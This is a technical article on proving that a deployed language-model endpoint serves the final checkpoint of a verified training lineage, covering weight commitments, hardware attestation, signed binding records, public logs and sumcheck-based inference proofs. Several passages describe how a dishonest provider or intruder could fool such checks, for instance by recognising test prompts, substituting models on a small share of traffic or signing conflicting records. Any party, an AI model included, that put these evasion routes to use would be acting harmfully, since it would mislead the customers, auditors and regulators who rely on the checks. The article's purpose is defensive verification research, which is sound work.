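# Verifying that a production AI endpoint serves the final checkpoint of a verified training lineage

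## What a verified checkpoint leaves unproved about the live service

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most people who use a model don't have its weights. They send requests to an endpoint, which is a network address together with a model name, and a company called the provider runs the model on its own machines and sends back text. Customers who build products on the model, researchers who publish test results under its name, and outside evaluators who judge whether it is safe all assume that the name stands for one particular set of weights.

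Cryptographers have developed ways to prove how a set of weights was produced while keeping the weights and training data secret. A verified lineage is a chain of checked training records that leads from a base model to a final set of saved weights, called the final checkpoint. Even a flawless chain does not establish which weights answer requests at the endpoint. That requires other evidence, about the serving machine or the answers themselves.

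### A sound chain and an unknown server

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It passes a request's tokens through a stack of layers, each a large calculation with the weights, and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write the result as p_θ(· | x_<i) = softmax(z_i), where θ stands for the weights, x_<i for the tokens before position i, and z_i for the scores at that position. The serving software then draws one token from this distribution (sampling), appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Because the draw is usually random, a single reply is weak evidence about the weights behind it, since the same weights can answer a request in different ways and other weights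 can give the same answer.

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a base model, meaning that it trains the model further on new data, and wants outsiders to be able to check the result without publishing the weights, which are its main asset. It can instead publish a short value that stands for them. The simplest is a weight digest, which is a hash of the weight file. A hash function condenses a file of any size into a short string, such that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. Anyone who holds the weight file can recompute the digest. A weight commitment typically mixes in a secret random number as well. It must be binding, so that the laboratory cannot later pass off other weights as the committed ones, and for secret weights it should be hiding, so that the published value reveals nothing about them. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) writes the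 commitments for one link in a chain as C₀ = Com(W₀; r₀) for the base model and C* = Com(W*; r*) for its successor, where W stands for the weights and r for the random numbers.

The laboratory links the two commitments with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true. Liang and colleagues define three properties such a proof must have. Completeness means that an honest prover can produce a proof of a true statement that the verifier accepts. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, the statement is that the difference W* − W₀ belongs to an agreed class of changes. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, prove a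 stronger statement, that a released model came from a public starting point under a declared training program and a committed dataset.

These chains are still expensive. Training is long-running, stateful and often randomised, which in the view of *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes it substantially harder to prove than a single answer. Akgül and colleagues restrict training to small add-on matrices and still report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per training step. Liang and colleagues, who consider it impractical to prove every step at the scale of a language model, cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for a modest image classifier. But grant the laboratory a perfect chain anyway, and follow a customer who relies on it:

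1. The customer downloads the commitments and the proofs and runs the checking software. Everything passes.
2. The customer sends a prompt to the endpoint under the advertised model name.
3. The provider's gateway, the software that receives requests, looks the name up in a routing table and forwards the prompt to one of many servers.
4. That server has at some earlier time loaded a weight file into memory. The weights as loaded for production are the served copy.
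5. The server computes a reply and the gateway returns it.

Only the first step involves the proofs. The routing table is an ordinary configuration that the provider can edit at any time, and no training record describes the deployment process that put the file on the server. If an engineer points the name at another model, every proof will still pass, because the check takes only C₀, C* and the proofs as inputs, and none of them has changed. This doesn't violate soundness, since nobody has proved anything false. It doesn't violate binding either, because binding stops the laboratory from opening C* to other weights, and serving a request doesn't require opening C*.

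Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that a provider that fine-tunes faithfully may still misbehave when it serves the model, and vice versa. They therefore define two separate tasks. Training verification checks whether a checkpoint θ_T resulted from T declared steps on a declared dataset, starting from a trusted θ₀. Inference verification takes a verified θ*, an input x and a claimed output y, and checks whether y came from running x through all the layers with θ*. Only the second definition includes the request and the reply. Proofs about a checkpoint's quality have the same limit. The protocol of Liang and colleagues can certify that a committed checkpoint reaches a given score on test sequences, including safety tests, that an auditor picked after the commitment, but the endpoint could still be running something else.

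Attaching the lineage proofs to every reply would not show that the verified checkpoint produced it, because the same proofs fit any reply. *ZKPROV* (2025), a protocol for proving which dataset a model was trained on, therefore includes a component that links the proof to the particular query and response, so that a provider cannot reuse a generic proof. Even then, a provider could pass off an old exchange as a new one. The usual defence is a nonce, a single-use number that the customer puts in the request and then looks for in the returned evidence.

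The provider could also sign each reply along with C*. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows who made a claim and makes the claim hard to disown, which is useful in a dispute, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint on proving API responses, objects that the signer is the party whose cheating the verifier hopes to detect.

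One way around the objection is to have hardware do the signing. A trusted execution environment is a processor mode that isolates a program from the machine's owner, so that the program's code and data stay intact even if an attacker controls the operating system. The processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key that the provider should be unable to access. This signed report is called an attestation.

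### What can differ behind the endpoint

Song lists ways that a provider holding the full weights could cheat, and some of these also appear among the alternative models listed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The table combines the two lists and adds whether the served copy would still match the final checkpoint in each case.

| What differs | What happens | Does the served copy match? |
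|---|---|---|
| Another model | A smaller, older or distilled model answers (distilled: trained to imitate a larger one), or one from another family | No |
| A later fine-tune | The provider has trained the final checkpoint further | No |
| Lower precision | The provider has rounded the weights to fewer bits each, which saves memory and time | Only approximately |
| Skipped computation | The server leaves out layers, or uses fewer of the specialised sub-networks ("experts") than the model calls for | It can |
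| Shortened context | The server drops earlier parts of the conversation | It can |
| Hidden settings | The provider changes the instructions that it adds to each request, or cuts the budget for reasoning | It can |
| Unchecked drafts | A small model guesses tokens ahead and the large one never confirms them | It can, though another model wrote some of the text |
| Cached answer | The server returns a stored reply to an identical or similar request | No weights are at work |

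A verifier who establishes that the right file is in the server's memory has dealt with the first two rows of the table, and can settle the third by comparing number formats. The server could still skip layers or return cached replies. Many providers openly serve rounded weights, which counts as substitution (answering with any model or precision other than the one claimed) only if they claimed a different precision. Honest servers also differ slightly in their arithmetic, so *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines service integrity as keeping the distribution of the service's complete replies within an agreed distance of the contracted model's distribution, with allowance for harmless differences due to batching and hardware.

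A provider can also substitute another model on only some requests, so even strong evidence about one reply doesn't show which model produced the others. Cai and colleagues model a service that sends a share p of its traffic to the promised model and the rest to a cheaper one. The customer's replies then follow the mixture p·P_spec + (1 − p)·P_alt, where P_spec and P_alt are the reply distributions of the two models. As p approaches 1, the mixture becomes harder to distinguish from honest service.

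### Cost-cutting, accident and intrusion

The obvious motive for serving a different model is money. Cai and colleagues give the example of a provider that sells Llama-3.1-405B but runs the 70-billion-weight version or an 8-bit copy. They also describe a milder case, in which a provider under heavy load reroutes requests to a less busy variant. Some rerouting is official policy. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its classifiers screened every prompt, and flagged prompts got either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. TechRadar's *ChatGPT n’utilise pas une seule IA* reports that one menu choice in the ChatGPT app can lead to different underlying models depending on the prompt. No single checkpoint could match a name like that, because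 it refers to a routing policy. The provider would have to commit to the policy and to every model it can route to.

Accidents can be just as large. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026), an opinion piece that relays Anthropic's own account, describes a 2025 routing error that grew from 0.8% of requests to 16% of traffic for Claude Sonnet 4. In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding tool to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning after idle sessions, and an added instruction to be brief. None of the three changed the model, so a check of the weights alone would have passed. Hardware can also change behaviour. ZDNet Korea's *AI에도 지문 있다…몰래 바뀐 모델 잡아내는 기술 등장* reports that after a monitoring system detected a change at the hosting company Parasail, the company confirmed that it had replaced hardware following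 a server failure.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* also raises the risk that an intruder, or an insider with access to the inference server, can swap the model or alter the tokens on their way out. The provider would then be a victim, so it has its own reasons to want evidence of what the endpoint serves.

How much a piece of evidence proves depends on why the endpoint is serving the wrong model. Routine monitoring has a fair chance of exposing a misconfigured router because nobody is trying to hide the error, but a dishonest provider can learn to recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Signed statements can fail even when the provider is honest. A provider with a routing bug will sign false statements in good faith, and an intruder who controls the signing software can produce whatever the verifier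 expects to see.

### Who checks, and what they hold

Customers with text-only access are in the weakest position. They have the request, the reply, any commitment the provider has published and perhaps the probabilities of a few tokens. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences for models sold as services and found no cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider that customers could adopt on their own. Customers can run statistical tests or switch to a provider that offers more protection. Those who buy through a reseller also have to trust the reseller.

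An auditor who receives the weights under an agreement can recompute the weight digest and run the model privately. But these checks cover only the file that the laboratory handed over, and someone still has to show that the endpoint runs the same model. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) report from the research organisation FAR.AI points out that without such evidence, a user cannot know whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version for which the results no longer hold. It also notes that outside evaluators often have few resources and little insight into how developers build their models.

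A regulator may hold no weights but can have legal powers that the others lack, such as the power to demand records or appoint an auditor. It also has a broader question to answer. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that one use Anthropic foresees for its prototype prover, FlashProve, is supporting regulators who require providers to serve only approved models. Such a rule covers all traffic over months, so a valid proof for one reply is very little evidence that a provider has complied.

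With an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, the public can do much of what the auditor does. Anyone can hash the file and run it at home or on rented machines, and no agreement limits what they may publish about the result. The doubt is usually about one of the many companies that host the model, and it is reasonable. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit in which 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models departed from the reference weights. The public still lacks the host's hidden instructions, its settings and the random numbers used to sample each token.

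The three kinds of evidence open to these verifiers differ mainly in what the verifier must trust. A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a reply follows from a request under the committed weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains that the verifier needs only the public commitment to check the proof and learns nothing about the weights. The verifier must still trust the mathematics, the checking software and that the commitment is the right one. With attestation, the verifier trusts the chip maker instead of the provider, which means relying on the maker's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to an owner who has physical access to it. Spot checks test a sample of requests, either by statistics on the replies or by a reference run, which repeats a served request on weights and software that the verifier trusts. The verifier must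 trust that the provider treated the sampled requests like all the others and, if someone else does the re-running, must trust that party too.

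## Stating the claim and linking the weight identifiers

"Our API serves the audited model" is too vague to check. A checkable claim has to name the endpoint, the model name, the dates and the weights:

> During period T, the provider used served copy S to compute every response from endpoint E for model name N. S is either identical to the final checkpoint with commitment C or the result of applying a named conversion K to that checkpoint.

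With W* again standing for the final checkpoint's weights, the claim has two parts:

1. Identity: S = K(W*). If the provider serves the checkpoint unchanged, K does nothing. If K rounds the weights to fewer bits, the rounding needs evidence of its own.
2. Use: for every request x that E received under name N during T, the response y came from running S on x with the stated settings.

Once someone has established that two sets of weights are identical, that stays true, but the claim that the endpoint uses those weights covers perhaps millions of events a day and can become false at any moment.

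Evidence about use usually supports a weaker claim than "every response". A proof about one response covers only that response, and it is weaker evidence if the customer had to request the proof in advance, because the provider then knew which request to handle properly. A report from one machine shows that the machine held S at the time of the report. It doesn't show that the machine handled any requests, and other machines may sit behind the same gateway.

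A random sample supports a statistical claim about all traffic. If the provider substitutes another model on 1% of responses, a sample of 100 misses every substitution with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. A sample of 300 misses them all about 5% of the time. Both figures assume that the provider couldn't tell which responses the verifier would pick.

Refuting the claim takes much less evidence than proving it, because the claim covers every response and one confirmed substitution during T makes it false. A provider that sends flagged prompts to a weaker model or returns cached answers has to list those cases as exceptions, or its claim will be false from the first day.

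### One set of weights, several identifiers

A training proof, an inference proof and a server's hardware report may each identify the weights by a different scheme. Checking that all three refer to W* would be easy if they used the same published value.

Liang and colleagues start by turning every weight into a whole number. They multiply it by a public scale s, round down, and take the result modulo a large prime. They then arrange the numbers of each weight tensor in a matrix M and commit to it row by row:

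C_i = Σ_j M[i][j]·g_j + ρ_i·h

Here the g_j and h are public points on an elliptic curve, and ρ_i is a fresh random number for each row. Including ρ_i makes C_i uniformly random whatever the row contains. Without it, anyone could confirm a guess about a row's contents by recomputing its commitment, a real danger because rounded weights take few values. The drawback is that committing to the same weights twice gives two lists with nothing visibly in common.

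A weight digest, by contrast, comes out the same every time, but it depends on every byte of the file. Saving the same weights in a different order or splitting them over more files changes it. The row commitments don't depend on the file's layout, but they lose detail in the rounding. With a scale of 2^16, for example, the weights 0.100001 and 0.100005 both become 6553. A row commitment therefore fixes only the rounded weights, and any checkpoint that rounds to the same whole numbers matches it.

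Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that writes a signed chain of records during training and replays a random selection of the steps, instead of producing a zero-knowledge proof of each one. When the trainer releases a checkpoint, the system hashes the weights together with a nonce, the previous record in the chain and the records of the latest step. It also stores the values of some randomly chosen weights and a "sketch", which is a hash of each weight matrix after projection onto a few fixed directions. To confirm that a checkpoint belongs to the chain, a verifier recomputes the sketch and the full hash and compares the sampled values. The verifier needs the weights to do this, so the method suits open-weight models and auditors with access. Because the full hash covers the chain's history as well as the weights, it won't equal an ordinary digest of the released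 file.

Three accurate documents about one model can therefore contain three values that look unrelated. The verifier can't rely on the provider's claim that these values identify the same model, since a dishonest provider could put the commitment of an audited checkpoint next to the digest of a cheaper model. The verifier can establish the link in three ways.

### Opening two commitments at one random point

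Suppose the training proof and the inference proof both use polynomial commitments. A polynomial commitment lets the prover reveal a hidden polynomial's value at one point and prove that the value is right. To treat weights as a polynomial, label each position in a list of 2^n whole numbers with n bits, b = (b_1, …, b_n), and write w(b) for the weight at that position. Exactly one polynomial has degree at most one in each variable and returns w(b) whenever its inputs are the bits b:

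f(X_1, …, X_n) = Σ_b w(b) · Π_k [b_k·X_k + (1 − b_k)(1 − X_k)]

The inputs can also be other elements of the field, here the whole numbers modulo a large prime. For example, the list of weights 3 and 5 gives the polynomial 3(1 − X) + 5X = 3 + 2X, and the list 3 and 6 gives 3 + 3X. These polynomials agree only at X = 0, so they will almost certainly differ at a random X from a large field. For longer lists, Liang and colleagues rely on the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which implies that two different polynomials of this kind agree at a random point with probability at most n/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field.

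The check runs as follows:

1. The provider publishes both commitments, C_1 and C_2.
2. The verifier draws a random point u, made up of n field elements. Alternatively, both sides derive u by hashing C_1 and C_2 together.
3. The provider opens both commitments at u, giving the values f_1(u) and f_2(u) with a proof of each.
4. The verifier checks the two proofs and confirms that the values are equal.

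A model with 2^35 weights (about 34 billion) needs 35 variables. In a field of about 2^192 elements, two different sets of weights pass with probability at most 35/2^192, or roughly 2^−187. This bound covers only an unlucky choice of random point. A provider could also cheat by breaking one of the commitment schemes, which is the larger risk. Liang and colleagues put the security of their proof at about 127 bits, and the commitments and their openings account for nearly all the remaining error.

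The order of the steps is essential. If the provider knew that the verifier would pick X = 2, it could replace the weights 3 and 5 with 1 and 4, because the polynomials 3 + 2X and 1 + 3X both equal 7 there. Even with 34 billion weights, matching the value at a known point is easy because it requires satisfying only one linear equation.

Both commitments must also list the weights in the same order, with the same scale and padding. If the scales differ, an honest provider's two lists will differ, and the provider must prove that one is a correct rescaling of the other. The opened value also leaks a little information, because it gives one linear equation in the secret weights. To avoid this, a provider can keep both values hidden and prove only that they are equal.

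The check fails if the two commitments use different fields. The same small whole numbers can sit in both lists, but f(u) is a huge sum that wraps around at a different prime in each field, so the results are unrelated. The provider then has to prove a relation between ordinary integers that doesn't wrap around in either field. Suppose every weight is a 16-bit signed number:

- The provider first proves, for both commitments, that every entry lies in the 16-bit range. Otherwise a large field element could stand for different integers in the two fields.
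- After both commitments are fixed, the verifier publishes a random seed, and both sides expand it into one random 128-bit coefficient per weight.
- The provider proves, in each field separately, that the sum of coefficient times weight equals the same integer z.

The sum stays below 2^(35+128+15) = 2^178 in size, so it doesn't wrap around even in the 192-bit field. If the lists differ anywhere, the two sums are equal with probability at most 2^−128. The link is still sound, but it takes more computation. The provider needs range proofs for 34 billion entries on each side, and the verifier has to expand 34 billion coefficients, unless the two agree on more structured ones that need a more careful analysis. Liang and colleagues work in a single field, so their measurements can't be used to estimate the computation needed here.

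A file hash can't be opened at a point. The provider could instead prove the entire hash computation in zero knowledge, but 2^35 weights at two bytes each fill about 69 gigabytes, which a standard hash such as SHA-256 would process in roughly a billion blocks. The other two methods are more practical for a commitment and a weight digest.

### A measured program that computes both values

A trusted execution environment can run a small program that reads the weight file and computes both identifiers. The provider publishes source code that anyone can build into the same binary, so verifiers know in advance which measurement the hardware should report. The program copies the file into protected memory piece by piece, feeding each piece to both the hash function and the routine that scales, rounds and commits. It then outputs the digest, the commitment, the scale, the weight order and a nonce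 from the verifier, and the hardware signs this output along with the program's measurement.

The program must read the file only once. The provider controls the disk, so if the program made one pass for the hash and another for the commitment, the provider could swap the file in between. The provider can also swap a piece of the file within a single pass if the program hashes that piece from ordinary memory and then fetches it again to commit to it.

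To reproduce a randomised commitment the provider has already published, the program needs the original random numbers as well as the weights. If the provider has discarded those numbers, it has to make a new commitment and link it to the old one with a proof.

The computation is fast enough to run once per checkpoint. Liang and colleagues measured 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters to commit to weights on an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, a model with 2^35 weights would take 70 to 80 minutes. However, their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and they didn't measure the computation inside a trusted execution environment.

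The verifier must trust the chip maker and the program's correctness, but nobody outside the provider sees the weights. Akgül and colleagues already allow optional hardware-signed "property cards" with their training proofs to attest the identity of the code and its constants. A card that also contained both weight identifiers would link them. The same kind of program can apply the conversion K and report the digests of its input and output, which links the served copy to the checkpoint.

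### Disclosure to an auditor

The provider can also show the weights to an auditor whom the verifiers trust. The auditor receives the file, the random numbers used in the commitment, and the exact rules for scale, order and padding. The auditor hashes the file, recomputes the commitment, compares both results with the published values, and signs a dated statement that names the hash and the commitment. If the provider converts the weights, the auditor can repeat the conversion and hash the result.

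This works for any pair of schemes, including the history-dependent hash of Liu and Sharma, and needs no new cryptography. The auditor doesn't have to run the model. The only drawbacks are that the auditor might be careless or dishonest, and that each extra copy of secret weights could leak. Adding a second auditor reduces the risk of a false statement but increases the risk of a leak. With an open-weight model, these problems mostly disappear, because anyone can repeat the computation if the provider also publishes the random numbers. The provider loses nothing by publishing them, since the weights are already public.

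### The binding record

Once the identifiers are linked, the provider still has to tie them to an endpoint. A binding record does this in one signed statement. The table lists the fields such a record needs, with entries for a fictional provider called Arbor. The short codes are the first digits of hashes.

| Field | What it fixes | Arbor's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The record's number and the hash of the previous record, so that a missing record is noticeable | 7, after 90c4 |
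| Endpoint | The exact address that customers use | Arbor's public chat API, version 1 |
| Model name | The exact name in the request, with any aliases | arbor-large-3 |
| Period | Start and end times | 1 to 31 October 2026 |
| Commitment | C, with its scheme, field, scale and weight order, and where to find the lineage proofs | Row commitments at scale 2^16; hash of the list b09d |
| Weight digest | The hash function and its result for the final checkpoint's file | SHA-256, 7c1e |
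| Link | The evidence that the commitment and the digest belong to the same weights | Signed output of a measured program |
| Conversion | The tool, version and settings that produced the served copy, with evidence, or "none" | 8-bit rounding, tool version 2.4, signed output of a measured program |
| Served copy | The digest of every weight file that servers load | SHA-256, 52fa |
| Settings | A digest of the tokenizer, hidden instructions and default options | e833 |
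| Exceptions | Requests that another model or a cache may answer | Flagged prompts go to arbor-small-2 |
| Signature | The signer, the public key and the date, covering all the other fields | Arbor's release key, 30 September 2026 |

Several of these fields matter more than they appear to. Without the period, a provider can defend an old record by saying that it described last month's service. If the commitment field leaves out the scale and the weight order, an auditor with the right file will compute the wrong value. If the settings are left out, a provider could change the hidden instructions and every weight identifier would still match. The exceptions need their own records so that customers can know what answers their flagged prompts.

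### Why the record belongs in a public log

A provider can still sign two different records for the same name and dates. It could show regulators a record with the audited checkpoint and give customers one with a cheaper model, whose digest would match what the servers report. Each group would find a valid signature and consistent values, so the contradiction would appear only if somebody compared the two records.

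An append-only public log makes that comparison possible. The usual design is a Merkle tree, in which the operator hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. The operator needs only about 20 hashes to prove that a log of a million records contains a particular one. It can also prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's unchanged, so nobody can delete or backdate an entry without being detected. The provider gives customers the record along with its position in the log and the proof of inclusion. The position and proof can't be fields of the record, because they don't exist until the record has been logged.

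Proof of inclusion alone isn't enough, because the provider could log both records and point each group to a different one. Customers need to be able to find every record for an endpoint and model name, and to reject the claim if two valid records overlap and disagree. Someone, such as a customer, journalist or paid monitor, also has to run this search regularly.

The log's operator could also cheat by keeping two trees and showing different roots to different people. To defend against this, verifiers can compare the roots they have received, or require several independent parties to sign each root after checking that it extends the last one. A provider can still log a false record, but it then makes the same signed false statement to everyone and can't withdraw it later.

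### How existing records compare

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes the closest existing system to such a log. The framework hashes every dataset, model and other artifact that enters or leaves a pipeline stage, and runs the stage inside a trusted execution environment. When the stage ends, software inside the pipeline uses a hardware-generated key to sign a record of the inputs, the outputs and what happened to them. Each record includes the hashes of its inputs' own records, so a verifier can trace a model's history. The records go into an append-only Merkle tree, which the prototype builds on Rekor, an existing public log for software signatures. In tests that fine-tuned two small language models, the framework added less than 8% to training time.

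A record of this kind would fit the conversion field of the binding record well, since it states that a measured program turned the file with one hash into the file with another. It helps less in establishing use. Spoczynski and colleagues include deployment among the stages they cover, but their records describe artifacts and pipelines and don't include hashes of customers' responses. They also assume that the log service is honest, so their threat model excludes an operator with two trees. Their prototype gets its hardware evidence from Intel processors, while large models run mostly on graphics processors and other accelerators. They name attestation on such hardware as a remaining difficulty.

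*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, documents how the team links weights to the endpoint that serves them, a step most lineage systems leave out. When the team converts a checkpoint for serving, the converter writes a manifest into the weight directory. This manifest records an identifier, the training run, the checkpoint's directory and iteration, and the earlier training behind it. The script that starts the server reads this manifest and writes a second one with the model's path, the served model name and the endpoint's address. The team keeps the model's identity separate from the endpoint's name because the same name can be used for several versions over time.

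The system also grades each link. A link is exact if the later stage read the earlier stage's manifest directly, and a path match if two separate records only mention the same file location. Otherwise it is marked as missing. This lets the team trace a bad test score back to a particular training run. But the listed fields contain names and file paths, not digests or signatures. If someone overwrites the weights in a directory, the manifests will still match, and the team can edit its local registry at any time. So an outsider who receives the manifests learns only what the institute believes it is serving. Most of the fields could still be used in a binding record, and adding a digest at each stage would make the overwriting detectable.

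*ZKPROV* approaches the problem from the other end and attaches evidence to each response. A provider fine-tunes a base model on an approved dataset and commits to the base weights, the change in the weights, and the dataset's signed description. For a prompt p and response r, it then hashes the commitment to the description together with p and r. Four proofs accompany the response:

- The dataset's owner signed the description.
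- The provider correctly computed certain check values, which are products of the weight change with vectors derived from the description.
- The committed weight change is the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights.
- The provider computed the hash of the description's commitment, p and r correctly.

The paper says that the combined proof demonstrates that "the response derives from a model trained on authenticated data". The four statements don't establish this, because none of them includes the claim that running the fine-tuned weights on p gives r. A provider could answer p with a cheaper model and hash that model's answer, and all four proofs would still pass, because the hash links the evidence to the text without showing that the weights produced it. The check values have a similar weakness. Any weight change has a product with a given vector, so a correct product doesn't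 show that training on the dataset caused the change. The protocol does link a signed dataset description, a base model and a committed set of weight changes. Linking these to the response would require a further proof covering the model's calculation from p to r.

### Following Arbor's record

Arbor's lineage ends with a list of row commitments whose hash is b09d. The final checkpoint has 2^35 weights in a 69-gigabyte file with digest 7c1e. Arbor runs the measured program on this file, and the signed output contains both b09d and 7c1e. A second measured program rounds the weights to 8 bits, producing a file of about 34 gigabytes with digest 52fa, and reports that this file came from the one with digest 7c1e. Arbor copies the 8-bit file to its servers, signs the binding record and submits it to the log.

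A customer searches the log for arbor-large-3 at Arbor's chat API and finds one record that is valid today. She checks its signature and proof of inclusion, and compares the log's root with the one independent parties have signed. She then follows the links between identifiers. The lineage proofs end at the commitments behind b09d, the first program's output links b09d to 7c1e, and the second program's output links 7c1e to 52fa. For both outputs, she compares the reported program measurement with the one she gets by building the published source code. These checks establish identity, as far as she trusts the chip maker and the two programs. To verify use, she requests a hardware report from the endpoint and confirms that the digest of the loaded weights is 52fa.

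Suppose an engineer loads a later fine-tune on the servers by mistake. The hardware report will contain a digest other than 52fa, and the customer's last check will fail. If Arbor logs a second record to satisfy an auditor, the customer's search will return two records. But suppose Arbor's gateway sends one request in twenty to a machine that runs a smaller model and never produces hardware reports. All her checks will still pass, because the record is valid, the chain from b09d to 52fa is intact, and the machine that answers her request for a report holds the right weights. She could find the substitution only with evidence about the responses themselves.

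## Proving that an answer follows from the committed weights

A proof of inference would expose the smaller model behind Arbor's gateway, because it covers one particular reply and the provider cannot produce a valid proof for a reply that the committed weights would not have given. Making the proof quick to check is the hard part. If a model uses 17 billion weights for each token, passing 1,024 tokens through it takes about 17 trillion multiplications. The customer doesn't have the hardware for that or, if the model is closed, the weights.

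### From commitment to checked reply

The provider commits once, then repeats the other steps for each request that it proves:

1. Commit. The provider turns the served copy into an integer version, which is a rewriting of the model in exact whole-number arithmetic, and publishes a commitment C to its weights.
2. Serve. The endpoint answers the request, and the provider keeps the prompt's tokens x and the reply's tokens y.
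3. Record. The provider runs x and y through the integer version and saves every intermediate result, such as the output of each layer.
4. Prove. From this record and the weights, the provider computes a proof π.
5. Verify. The customer's software takes C, the model's architecture, x, y and π, and accepts or rejects.

If the model always picks its highest-scoring token, the proof establishes this statement:

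> There are weights W and random numbers r such that C = Com(W; r) and, at every checked position t, y_t is the highest-scoring token under the model with weights W, given x and the reply before t.

The statement doesn't include a machine or a time, so the provider can answer immediately and prove the statement hours later on other hardware. Recording is also faster than generating the answer, because the whole text is already known and the provider can process all its tokens together.

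The proof shows that the text follows from the committed weights, not how the server produced it. A server that skips layers or drops half the conversation will usually produce different text from the full model, and then no valid proof exists. If the shortcut happens to give the same text, the proof still succeeds, and the customer has lost nothing. An honest provider can also be unable to prove its answer, because production servers use floating-point arithmetic and may choose a different token from the integer version used in the proof.

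### Reducing a matrix product to one value

Most of a language model's computation consists of matrix products Y = XW, where each row of X describes one token and W is a matrix of weights. Checking every entry of Y directly would mean repeating the multiplication. The sumcheck protocol avoids this by letting the verifier check a single value of a polynomial that represents W.

The polynomial is the same kind that can link two commitments, with the bits now labelling a matrix's rows and columns. Here M̃ stands for the polynomial of a matrix M. If Y = XW, then for all field elements a and b

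Ỹ(a, b) = Σ_k X̃(a, k)·W̃(k, b),

where k runs over the bit labels of X's columns. If even one entry of Y is wrong, the two sides differ at almost every point (a, b).

A 2-by-2 example shows the whole check. The field is the whole numbers modulo 97, so −1 is the same as 96. Let X have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let W have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 1). The correct product Y then has the rows (19, 8) and (43, 22). For a matrix of this size,

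M̃(a, b) = (1 − a)(1 − b)·M₀₀ + (1 − a)b·M₀₁ + a(1 − b)·M₁₀ + ab·M₁₁.

The provider has already committed to W, and the verifier knows X and the claimed Y.

1. The verifier draws a = 3 and b = 5 and computes Ỹ(3, 5) = 8·19 − 10·8 − 12·43 + 15·22 = −114, which is 80 modulo 97.
2. The provider now has to show that X̃(3, 0)·W̃(0, 5) + X̃(3, 1)·W̃(1, 5) = 80. It works out the polynomial g(K) = X̃(3, K)·W̃(K, 5) = (7 + K)(10 − 33K) and sends it in the form g(K) = 70 + 70K + 64K².
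3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 10 = 80.
4. The verifier draws K = 4 and computes g(4) = 16.
5. The provider opens its commitment at the point (4, 5), which gives W̃(4, 5) = 72 and a proof that this value is right.
6. The verifier computes X̃(3, 4) = 11 and checks that 11·72 = 792, which is 16 modulo 97.

Now suppose the provider computed the answer with a 2 in the lower right corner of W instead of the committed 1. Y then has rows (19, 10) and (43, 26), so Ỹ(3, 5) = 23. The provider can send the matching polynomial, g(K) = 70 + 8K + 69K², and pass step 3, because 70 + 50 = 23 modulo 97. However, g(4) is now 42. Since X̃(3, 4) is still 11, the provider would need to open W̃(4, 5) as 92, but the commitment only opens to 72.

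A provider could also send a false g and pass by luck. It has to send g before it learns K, and two different quadratics agree at no more than 2 of the 97 possible values. The verifier's draw of a and b gives the provider a similarly small chance. The combined chance is at most 4 in 97, and real systems make it far smaller by using much larger fields.

For larger matrices, the protocol removes the bits of k one at a time. If W has 4,096 rows, k has 12 bits, so the provider sends 12 quadratics, one per round. In every round the verifier checks that the new quadratic's values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous quadratic's value at the last random point. Multiplying 1,024 token rows by a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes 17 billion multiplications, but the provider's messages contain only 36 numbers. In a field of 2^128 elements, a wrong product passes with probability at most about 2^−122.

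Inside a real model, the verifier doesn't know X or Y because both are intermediate results, so the check runs backwards from the reply. Each sumcheck ends with claims about one value of W̃ and one value of X̃. Since X is the previous layer's output, the claim about X̃ is where the check of that layer starts. This continues down to the prompt's tokens, which the verifier knows. The remaining claims are about the weights, with one or more values for each matrix, and the provider can usually combine them with random coefficients and prove them all with one opening.

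The opening can use elliptic curves, as in the training proofs of Liang and colleagues, or hash functions. In a typical hash-based scheme, the provider extends the list of weights with an error-correcting code, so that the extended versions of any two different lists differ in a large share of their positions. It then hashes the extended list into a Merkle tree and publishes the root as the commitment. During an opening, the verifier checks random positions using the hashes that connect each one to the root, and these hashes make the proofs large.

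The protocol as described isn't zero-knowledge. In the example, anyone who knows X could divide g(K) by 7 + K and learn a combination of the secret weights. To protect the weights, the prover adds random masks to the polynomials and the committed list, chosen so that the checks still work.

### Rounding, softmax and other steps

Sumcheck handles sums and products directly, but expressing the exponentials and divisions in softmax, or the comparisons between scores, as field arithmetic takes a lot of computation. Provers use lookup tables for these operations instead. Both sides agree on a table that lists every allowed input with its output, and the provider shows that each input-output pair in its record appears in the table.

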